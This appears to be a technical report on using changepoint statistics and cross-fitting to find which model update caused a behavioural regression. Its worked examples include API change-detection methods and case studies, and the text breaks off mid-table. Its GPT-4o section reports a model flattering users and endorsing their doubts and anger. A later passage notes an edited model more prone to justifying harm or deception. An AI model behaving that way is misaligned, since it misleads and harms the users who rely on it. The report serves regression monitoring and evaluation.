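# Locating behavioural regressions across model updates: cross-fitted changepoint estimation and the reuse of tuning data

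## Versions, probes and changepoints

Changepoint detection is the statistical problem of finding where the pattern in an ordered sequence of data changes. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1940s, and geneticists and economists apply the methods to genomes and financial series. The same problem arises when a company updates a deployed language model many times, because one of the updates may make it less safe or less capable. If someone has run the same test prompts on every release, the results form an ordered sequence, and the update that made the model worse is a changepoint in it.

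The practical question is which update introduced a behavioural regression. Searching for that update uses the same data more than once, which can bias the answer. Cross-fitting, which means fitting a model on one part of the data and scoring it on another, is a proposed remedy. Whether it works depends on whether the analyst or the developer is reusing the data.

Sometimes developers can identify the update that caused a regression without using statistics. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's offline tests had mostly looked good, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and tests can reveal changes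 only in the behaviour they measure.

Other regressions are harder to locate. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it changed the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, to tell the model to keep answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce it.

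### Versions, probes and segments

None of those three changes touched the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so "version" here means the state of the whole deployed system between two updates. That state consists of the weights, system prompt, settings and serving software.

People outside the company may not know when a model's version changes. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the reason. One failure is weak evidence for that, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It is still useful for outside analysts to record the date of every test as well as the model's name.

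In this report, a probe is a fixed test prompt with a scoring rule. The rule gives each answer a score, in the simplest case 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the word for a small classifier trained on a network's activations.) The probe set is the collection of probes that the analyst runs on every version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a very similar setup, with a frozen suite of tests that reruns automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change.

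A segment is a run of consecutive versions that the analyst treats as behaving alike. A changepoint is a position in the sequence after which the distribution of results differs. Some authors number a changepoint by the last item before the change and others by the first item after it, so "changepoint 7" in one paper is "changepoint 8" in another. This report uses the last item before the change. A changepoint at 7 therefore means that version 7 still behaved in the old way and that the update that produced version 8 is the suspected cause.

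Looking at the whole sequence of versions can produce fewer false alarms than comparing each version only with the one before. Software engineers have found this with performance tests, which measure things like response time. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a fixed threshold, such as flagging any release whose mean response time is 10% above its predecessor's, produces many false alarms. MongoDB, a database company, had far fewer false alarms after its engineers put the results of successive versions in order and searched the series for changepoints.

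### The segmentation objective

The usual way to search is to give every possible segmentation a cost and take the cheapest. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Changepoint Detection in Complex Models*, write the cost in a general form that covers most of the methods in use. For changepoints τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K in a sequence of length n, it is

L(0, τ₁] + L(τ₁, τ₂] + … + L(τ_K, n] + γK.

Here L(s, t] is the loss on the segment from item s + 1 to item t, meaning the prediction error of whatever model the analyst fits there. That model may be as simple as a single failure rate. The last term is the penalty, which adds γ for each changepoint. Without it, the segmentation with the lowest total loss would usually have a changepoint at every possible position, because two fitted rates match the data at least as closely as one.

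This section and later ones use an invented example. A developer releases 12 versions, and an analyst runs 400 probes on each, for 4,800 results in all. The true failure rate is 5% in versions 1 to 7 and 9% in versions 8 to 12. Every failure count below equals its expected value, which is 20 per version before the change and 36 after it.

With these numbers, comparing neighbouring versions would produce many false alarms. If the analyst flagged any version whose failure count was at least 10% above its predecessor's, chance alone would trigger a flag in more than a third of the comparisons among versions 1 to 7, where nothing changes.

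For the segmentation objective, let the loss be squared error. In a segment with m results and failure rate p, the squared distances of the zeros and ones from p add up to m × p × (1 − p). One segment for everything has a failure rate of 320/4,800, or 6.67%, and a loss of 298.67. A cut after version 7 gives 2,800 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 133.0 on the left and 2,000 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 163.8 on the right, together 296.8. The cut lowers the loss by 1.87. A shortcut gives the same figure. When the two sides hold m₁ and m₂ results with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the reduction is

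m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × (p₁ − p₂)² = (2,800 × 2,000/4,800) × 0.04² = 1.87.

Whether 1.87 is a lot depends on the noise. A single result has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 before the change and 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819 after it. The average over the 12 versions is (7 × 0.0475 + 5 × 0.0819)/12, about 0.0618. In units of this noise variance the gain from the cut is 1.87/0.0618, or 30.2. The same arithmetic for the neighbouring cuts gives:

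| Cut after version | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Reduction in squared error | Gain in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 0.95 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 1.33 | 21.6 |
| 7 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 1.87 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 1.31 | 21.1 |
| 9 | 5.9% | 9.0% | 0.87 | 14.1 |

In real data the counts vary around their expected values. This variation adds about one unit on average to the gain of any given cut, but it can raise or lower the gain by much more.

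The gain from a cut has to exceed the penalty. Zheng, Eckley and Fearnhead (2019), in *Consistency of a range of penalised cost approaches for detecting multiple changepoints*, measure loss in the same units and prove that, for Gaussian noise and large enough changes, a penalty slightly above 2 ln T recovers the right number of changepoints as the number of data points T grows. For T = 4,800, 2 ln T is about 17. The cut after version 7 therefore lowers the penalised loss by 30.2 − 17 = 13.2. At these expected counts, a second cut would not reduce the loss but would add another penalty of 17, so the segmentation with the lowest penalised loss has exactly one changepoint, in the right place.

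The figure of 17 is only illustrative. The theorem assumes Gaussian data, but probe results are zeros and ones. It also requires the length of the shortest segment, multiplied by the squared change in noise units, to be at least 16 ln T, which is about 136 here, and the example reaches only 52. Zheng and colleagues did not try to make their constants tight. The threshold of 17 is also probably too strict, because the analyst may cut only at the 11 places between versions and so has far fewer chances of finding a spurious gain than in a search over 4,799 places.

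### Why the search finds the exact minimum

With 12 versions there are 11 gaps, each with or without a cut, hence 2¹¹ = 2,048 segmentations. A computer can try them all. With 100 versions it cannot, and the standard way out is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones first and storing the answers. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, derive the method by asking where the last changepoint lies. Let F(t) be the lowest possible cost for the first t versions alone. Then

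F(t) = min over s < t of { F(s) + L(s, t] + γ }, with F(0) = −γ.

The odd starting value cancels the penalty on the first segment, which has no changepoint in front of it.

To see why the minimum is exact, suppose the best segmentation of the first t versions has its last changepoint at s. The part before s must be the best segmentation of the first s versions, because otherwise replacing it with a better one would lower the total. The replacement wouldn't change the last segment's loss, since the cost is a sum over segments and each segment has its own separately fitted model. The analyst therefore needs only F(s) from everything before s, and can compute F(1), F(2) and so on in turn, recording the best s each time. Tracing these records back from the end gives the changepoints.

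For the last step of the example, F(12), the main candidates in noise units are:

- no cut: 4,830.2
- last cut after version 6: 1,843.7 + 2,965.0 + 17.0 = 4,825.6
- last cut after version 7: 2,150.9 + 2,649.1 + 17.0 = 4,817.0
- last cut after version 8: 2,689.8 + 2,119.2 + 17.0 = 4,826.0

The whole calculation needs the loss of 78 segments, since n versions contain n(n + 1)/2 runs of consecutive versions, so the work grows with the square of n. Killick and colleagues add a pruning rule that discards positions which can never again be the last changepoint. Under some conditions, this reduces the work to a constant multiple of n while keeping the result exact. The unpruned method is called optimal partitioning. Pein and Shah (2021), in *Cross-validation for change-point regression*, warn that some authors also use this name for the version in which the analyst fixes the number of changepoints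 instead of a penalty, which is commonly called segment neighbourhood.

A method that finds the exact minimum can still put the changepoints in the wrong places. Binary segmentation, an older method, makes the best single cut, then the best cut within each half, and so on. It can miss the minimum, yet when Costa and colleagues ran 12 methods on performance series from three companies, it agreed best overall with the changepoints that human experts had marked. They left out series with fewer than 50 points, so the ranking may not hold for a series of only a dozen versions.

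### Detecting a change and locating it

Two of the wrong cuts in the table, after versions 6 and 8, also clear the penalty of 17. An analyst who considered only one of them would rightly conclude that something had changed but would blame the wrong update. There can be enough data to show that a changepoint exists well before there is enough to locate it.

*Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) works out what is needed to detect and to locate a single change in the mean. Detection depends on the changepoint's energy, which grows with the size of the change and with the amount of data on both sides of it. The square of the energy is exactly the gain computed above, so in the example the energy is √30.2, about 5.5. The detection threshold for n data points is √(2 ln ln n), which is about 2.1 for 4,800. Once the energy is above the threshold,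 the typical error in location depends only on the size of the change and the noise, and is of the order of the noise variance divided by the squared change. In the example that is 0.0618/0.0016, or about 39 results, and each version has 400. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests that the estimated date will usually fall on the right version.

More versions therefore help to detect the change but hardly help to locate it. If the analyst had stopped at version 8, the cut after version 7 would have gained only 9.1 units. The gain is 16.1 with version 9, still short of the penalty of 17, and 21.7 with version 10, so it first clears the penalty two updates after the bad one. The correct cut leads the cut after version 6 by 8.6 units with all 12 versions, and this lead cannot exceed 400 × 0.0016/0.0618, or 10.4, however many versions follow. The analyst needs more probes per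 version to date the change more firmly.

Even a correct date only identifies the update where a developer can start looking, and an update may contain several changes. OpenAI's April 2025 release, for example, combined several that had each looked beneficial alone. Anthropic confirmed the harm from its instruction about short answers by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

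### Held-out data and the two reuses

Held-out data are results that the analyst uses only to measure a model's prediction error, not to fit the model. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) defines cross-validation as splitting the data, once or several times, into a part for fitting and a part for measuring error, then selecting the candidate with the smallest estimated error.

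In the calculations above, the analyst fitted a failure rate to each segment and measured the loss on the same results, which gives the in-sample loss. With one rate per segment, this does little harm, since fitting the rate lowers the segment's loss by about one noise unit on average. With a flexible segment model, such as one that predicts failure from the text of the prompt, the in-sample loss can fall so far that its minimum is at the wrong changepoint. Qian and colleagues propose cross-fitting as a remedy for this reuse of data by the analyst.

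The developer's reuse of the probes comes before the analyst's. A company that consults its probe results while training a model, writing a system prompt or picking a release candidate is tuning on the probes, and this affects all the results before the analyst splits them.

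## What counts as a behavioural regression

A behavioural regression is a lasting fall, larger than a stated tolerance, in a behaviour that the probes measure. To make this exact, let B be the average score over a segment, with higher scores meaning better behaviour. A changepoint at τ is a regression with tolerance ε if

B(segment ending at τ) − B(segment starting at τ + 1) > ε

and the second segment lasts at least as long as a minimum that the analyst chose beforehand.

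*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change between one version and the next that exceeds a threshold. Its example is a medical chatbot that should tell users to call for help in an emergency. The chatbot does so for 85% of urgent prompts in its first version, 90% in its second and 20% in its third, so with a threshold of 10 points only the last change is a shift. This definition also covers improvements and single bad releases that the next release repairs. Requiring a regression to be lasting excludes such temporary drops. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats changes in refusals or unsafe answers as changes of regime rather than isolated errors.

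The tolerance depends on how much harm a given fall in performance would do, so it cannot be estimated from the test results alone. In the invented example, the failure rate rises by 4 points, from 5% to 9%. If the results are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.0475/2,800 + 0.0819/2,000), or 0.76 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.5 points. (The interval is somewhat optimistic if the analyst picked the date from the same results.) With a tolerance of 2 points, the rise counts as a regression because the whole interval is above 2. With a tolerance of 3 points, the best estimate is above the tolerance but part of the interval is below it. With a tolerance of 5 points, there is no good evidence of a regression. Some changepoint tests build a tolerance for small shifts into the search itself.

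Abraham and Bucknall (2026) write in *Silent Updates* that AI governance frameworks often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without tying those words to a clear behavioural threshold. They propose a full re-evaluation when capabilities or refusals shift past a set amount, new documentation when outputs drift on a large set of prompts, and only a logged disclosure when a component such as the system prompt changes. The numbers they give for these triggers are illustrative.

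Other researchers use a stricter definition with no tolerance. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) likewise defines a regression as a strict loss of something the earlier version could do. With one of its prompts for judging search results, the upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. If any lost item counts, almost every update is a regression, and so is undoing it. An average with a tolerance avoids this, although the analyst still has to decide which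 probes to average over.

### Changes that may not be regressions

Detecting that a hosted model has changed in some way is now cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor endpoints, the addresses through which other people's programs access a provider's models. They send the single letter "x" and request one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. The method compares averages of these numbers because they fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, since a server processes each request in a batch with others and may use different hardware each time.

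Suppose an analyst has N responses from each of two periods. For each of the n tokens that appear in them, let aᵢ be its average log probability in the first period and bᵢ its average in the second. The test statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

If two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.58 and −1.08 in the second, then S = (0.08 + 0.12)/2 = 0.10. A permutation test shows whether 0.10 is large. The analyst pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, computes S again and repeats this many times. If the model did not change, the real S should be typical of the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

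Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for an older method that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the older method. Log-probability tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning, a small adjustment of the weights in response to one training example.

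The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 real endpoints for more than four months. They used a stricter rule than the permutation test, comparing neighbouring windows of 24 responses and flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details.

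None of the 37 is known to be a regression. In one case the output tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that compares the distribution of short answers to a fixed set of prompts. In December 2025 it flagged a change at a provider called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The deployed system had changed, but nobody showed that the answers got worse.

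Log-probability tracking works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those its developers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Its successor, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output tokens. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two likeliest tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose its likeliest token, an ordinary prompt gives the same token every time, but a border input gives sometimes one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which only one of them appears.

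To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They later send these prompts again and compare the answers. The simplest test reports a change whenever a token appears in one batch of answers but not the other. With only three new answers to a single prompt, this test would often report a change when there was none, because two equally likely tokens give three identical answers a quarter of the time. In practice, the researchers measure how far the token frequencies have moved and average over five prompts. On the benchmark, this reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, whereas the best earlier method that uses only tokens needed $67 to reach 0.88.

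They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the measure stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of the eight matches a change listed in a public changelog, when the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

A flagged change marks where a version boundary probably lies. To show whether behaviour got worse, the analyst needs probe results from both sides of the boundary, and must have collected the earlier ones in time, because the old version may no longer be available. Trackers that monitor the first token can also miss regressions. If a provider made answers shorter by adjusting when the model stops, the first token could stay the same.

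### Averages that hide opposite changes

An average can stay nearly level while many individual results change. Psychologists have a related problem when a group of patients improves on average but some patients get worse. Their Reliable Change Index divides a patient's change in score by the standard error of the difference, and they call the change reliable if the result is beyond ±1.96. Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models in *Beyond the Mean*, with test questions in place of patients.

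The test had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli asked each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters every question ten times, for a total of 80,000 answers. The models formed two pairs, each with one model from before an update and one from after. In the table, "churn" is the share of questions that changed reliably in either direction.

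| Update | Average accuracy | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 28.0% |

Llama's and Qwen's averages both rose by less than 3 points, yet results changed on more than a fifth of the questions. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

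The Llama figures are less certain than the Qwen ones. Cacioli used a single standard error of 0.085 for all Llama questions, so a change of 0.2 in the share of correct answers counts as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard deviation of 0.22 by chance alone. Some of the smaller changes are therefore probably noise. Most are too large to be noise, since 71% of the reliable changes for Llama and 84% of those for Qwen were at least 0.4. The paper also gives two totals for changed Llama questions, 426 in one place and 591 (321 better and 270 worse) in another.

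Cacioli's permutation test appears to measure whether deteriorations make up more than half of the changes, and it provides little evidence about whether they are real. It therefore does little to weaken the Qwen result, even though Qwen had only 254 deteriorations and the test gave 299 as the number that chance could produce. Flipping a coin for the direction of each of the 560 Qwen questions that changed would also give a 95th percentile of about 299.

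Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same pattern in larger commercial models with a more careful experiment. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When they shuffled the version labels on each question's answers, they found no changes. With the real labels, they found both improvements and regressions in all nine combinations of three upgrades and three benchmarks. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 while 8.3% of the prompts got worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so these rates would be lower on very easy or very hard questions.

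Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on the scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the IFBench average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under a looser rule that forgives small formatting errors. This change would be a regression for a program that parses the model's output, but a person reading the same output might not notice it. The definition of a probe therefore includes its scoring rule.

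Detecting changes on individual questions requires repeated answers to each one. Cacioli compared the ten-answer results for Llama with a single answer per question at temperature zero. The single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions they flagged had not reliably changed. There is also no dependable shortcut for predicting which questions will flip. Sheng and Lu tested signals such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' outputs, and found that the best signal depended on the task and the update.

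A changepoint search can miss movement that cancels out in the overall failure rate. Suppose that after version 7 of the invented example, half the probes go from a 5% failure rate to 9% while the other half go from 5% to 1%. The overall rate stays at 5%, so a segment model with a single failure rate gains nothing from a cut there. A segment model with a separate rate for each half gains (1,400 × 1,000/2,400) × 0.04² = 0.93 from each, or 1.87 in total. That is about 40 noise units, far above the penalty of 17. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) similarly reports churn alongside the net change in accuracy for successive revisions of a prompt. Nobody knows in advance which probes belong together, so a segment model has to be flexible enough to identify the groups.

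### Regressions without new weights

The three faults behind Claude Code's decline all lay in what Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, calls the "harness", the software around the model. Anthropic gives a start and an end for each fault:

| Fault | Began | Ended | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
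| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions once idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The six dates divide the spring into seven periods. From 4 to 26 March, only the lower effort was active. It then overlapped with the deletion bug until 7 April, and the bug continued alone until 10 April. There was no known fault from 10 to 16 April. The instruction about short answers then caused a new decline for four days. A correct changepoint analysis would have to find three falls and three recoveries, but a minimum segment length of a week would exclude the last fault.

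Users experienced different sequences of problems. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed a problem only after 16 April, while someone who kept the default and often came back to old sessions would have had trouble from early March. Pooling their experiences gives a series that gets worse, partly recovers and gets worse again, by amounts that depend on who is in the sample. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

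Mixing affected and unaffected sessions also makes changes much harder to detect. If a bug affects one session in ten, the average over all sessions shifts by only a tenth as much as the average over the affected ones. The gain from a cut grows with the square of the shift, so for the same number of results it is about a hundredth as large. Probes that resume a session after an hour's break would avoid this loss if the analyst keeps their results as a separate series.

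Anthropic's evaluations failed to stop the three faults for different reasons. Internal tests showed that the lower effort setting slightly reduced intelligence, but Anthropic accepted this in return for much faster answers. Users disagreed with the company about how much loss was acceptable. The deletion bug got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests because it occurred only in stale sessions. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how the model's thinking was displayed also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Staff were also using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026).

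Anthropic tested the instruction about short answers internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. It later measured a 3% drop, which is easy to miss even with suitable probes. With 400 probes on each of two versions, a rise in failures from 5% to 8% is only 1.7 standard errors. The instruction also shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so an outside analyst would have had trouble separating their effects. Anthropic could separate them because it also tested the prompt on Opus 4.6 and found the same drop.

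Real use can provide evidence that a company's tests do not. InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching problems first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it is fairly consistent with the symptoms she reported. Session files are weaker evidence than probes of when a change occurred, because users' tasks vary from week to week.

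The log-probability trackers would not have helped, because they send their requests to the API, which Anthropic says the faults did not affect. A dated log of changes to every component would have given an analyst a list of candidate updates, but outsiders seldom have one. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through an API and found none that lets an outsider verify that the system now in service is the one in the company's published safety evaluation.

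### Regressions that no probe measures

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows a different kind of failure, because the company had plenty of test results and most of them looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its process for approving releases did not include tests from that research. The company relied on the positive results and started the rollout on 24 April 2025. By Sunday, 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and later withdrew the update.

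A likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also measured users' approval, so a changepoint search on their results would probably have found an improvement at the update that made the model sycophantic. A search on the offline evaluations would probably have found no change.

Under the definition at the start of this section, the update was not a regression relative to OpenAI's probe set, but it would have been one relative to a probe set that covered sycophancy. The location of a regression always depends on the probes, so two analysts can run different probes on the same versions, blame different updates and both be right. When a search finds no changepoint, an analyst can conclude at most that no probed behaviour fell by a detectable amount, and even this is doubtful if the developer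 has tuned on the probes.

In exploratory trials, *Test Before You Deploy* found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk could reveal regressions that overall scores missed. A developer who has kept the old versions can also write new probes after an incident and run them on the whole sequence. Users of a hosted model usually cannot run new probes on old versions, and the model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the single name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

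### Searching for unexpected side-effects

Someone still has to think of a behaviour before writing a probe for it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group a large bank of prompts by topic, have the old and new models answer each prompt, and then split the prompts in each group into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

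The hypothesis is tested only on the held-out prompts in the second set, because a hypothesis written to fit 20 pairs of answers will often fit those pairs by accident. Another language model receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the description. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

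To test the method, the researchers gave a model 36 different personas through hidden instructions. The method recovered the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. They then applied it to three real changes, in one of which an editing technique had altered ten facts in a Llama model. Standard yes-or-no personality tests showed almost no difference, but the method showed that the edited model often changed the subject to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

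The results depend heavily on the prompts. One of the other changes was an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. For this model, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality prompts passed, while about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked for a continuation of a text about a person or thing. On those prompts, the altered model left more answers blank and made more factual errors. Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures.

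The method compares two models at a time and does not search for when a change happened. It costs about $0.09 per hypothesis on average, so testing the 200 hypotheses in the full set of prompts costs roughly $18 for one pair of models, or about $200 for the 11 neighbouring pairs in a sequence of 12 versions. Comparing only the first and last versions would be cheaper, and the analyst could then turn any confirmed difference into a probe and run it on every version in between. The probes should use fresh prompts, because a difference will tend to look larger than it is on prompts chosen partly because they showed it.

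## How reusing data misplaces a changepoint

A segment model tends to look more accurate on the results used to fit it than on new ones, because fitting adjusts the model to chance variation in those results that will not recur. Statisticians call this gap optimism and define it as the expected error on new data minus the expected in-sample loss. If a segment model has an expected in-sample loss of 95 and an expected error of 105 on a new set of the same size, its optimism is 10.

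Optimism biases the estimated changepoint only if some segmentations have more of it than others. The search chooses the segmentation with the lowest total, and if 10 is subtracted from every total, the same segmentation still has the lowest.

### How much optimism a model has

Let yᵢ be a result and fᵢ the value that the fitted model gives for it. Suppose the analyst could run the same prompt again and get an independent result yᵢ′. On expanding (yᵢ′ − fᵢ)² and (yᵢ − fᵢ)² and taking the expected difference, everything cancels except twice the covariance of yᵢ and fᵢ. Adding up over the segment gives an identity that *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) states as

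optimism = 2σ² × df, where df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, fᵢ).

Here σ² is the noise variance, assumed to be the same for every result, and df is the degrees of freedom. The covariance measures how much the fitted value follows random variation in its own result. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) calls these terms "self-influence". A prediction that the analyst fixed before seeing the data has no self-influence, so its df is 0. A model that reproduces all m results in a segment has a df of m. An ordinary linear regression with p coefficients has a df of p, so its optimism is proportional to the number of coefficients.

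"New data" can mean new answers to the same prompts or answers to new prompts, and the identity covers only the first. The distinction matters for models that predict failure from the prompt's text, but not for a single failure rate, which is estimated without using that text.

### A single rate per segment

Take a segment of m results with true mean μ, constant noise variance σ² and fitted mean ȳ. The in-sample loss is

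Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − m(ȳ − μ)².

The first sum on the right has expected value mσ². The fitted mean has variance σ²/m, so the last term has expected value σ², and the expected in-sample loss is (m − 1)σ². On m new results, the error in ȳ adds to the loss instead of reducing it, so the expected loss is (m + 1)σ². The optimism is therefore 2σ² per segment, regardless of the segment's length.

With K changepoints there are K + 1 segments, and the total optimism is 2(K + 1)σ² wherever the changepoints lie. In the invented example with one changepoint, that is 4 noise units for each of the 11 possible cuts. On average, the cuts differ only in the error added by giving one rate to versions that behave differently, which is zero for the correct cut after version 7 and 8.6 units for the cut after version 6. An analyst who fits a single pass rate and knows the number of changes does not need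 cross-fitting to locate them. If the number is unknown, the analyst has to compare segmentations with different amounts of optimism, and the penalty must correct for the difference.

The derivation assumes constant noise. Under this assumption, fitting two rates should lower the in-sample loss by 2 noise units on average for every cut. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends on the failure rate. With the example's actual variances, the average reduction rises from 1.8 units for a cut after version 1 to 2.3 for a cut after version 11. This difference is too small to matter beside a lead of 8.6.

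Reusing data can matter more when failure rates differ greatly. An unnecessary cut among versions that fail half the time lowers the loss by 0.25 on average, about 25 times as much as one among versions that fail 1% of the time. A search for several changepoints will therefore tend to put the spare ones where the results are noisiest. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *Segmentation of the mean of heteroscedastic data via cross-validation*, find that most existing changepoint procedures are not robust to unequal noise, but that procedures based on cross-validation can be.

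The same reasoning applies to larger models of fixed size. A regression on ten features that the analyst chose in advance has an optimism of 20 noise units in every segment with more than ten results, so the optimism is large but the same for every cut.

### Complexity that varies with the segment

To see when optimism does harm, let a segmentation's misfit be the amount by which its expected error on new data exceeds that of the true segmentation. Then, apart from a constant,

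expected in-sample loss = misfit − optimism.

A wrong segmentation has a lower in-sample loss than the true one if its extra optimism is larger than its misfit. This can happen when the fitting method adapts model complexity to the data in each segment, but not when optimism is the same for every segmentation.

The lasso, a common method of this kind, is a linear regression with a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so selects variables. A cross-validated lasso chooses λ separately for each segment by testing several values on held-out parts of that segment. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of df when λ is fixed.

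Suppose that, before an update, a model's failures depend on five features of the prompt, and that afterwards they depend on five others. The true split has two segments in which the lasso selects five variables each. That makes a df of 10 and an optimism of 20. Now move the cut so that one segment contains versions from both sides of the update. All ten features help to predict failure there. With more to predict, cross-validation also tends to choose a smaller λ, and a smaller λ lets in further variables that fit only by chance. Say that the lasso selects 30 variables in the mixed segment and five in the other, for a df of 35 and an optimism of 70. If the misfit is 40, the tally in noise units is:

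| | True split | Wrong split |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 0 | 40 |
| Optimism | 20 | 70 |
| In-sample loss (misfit − optimism) | −20 | −30 |
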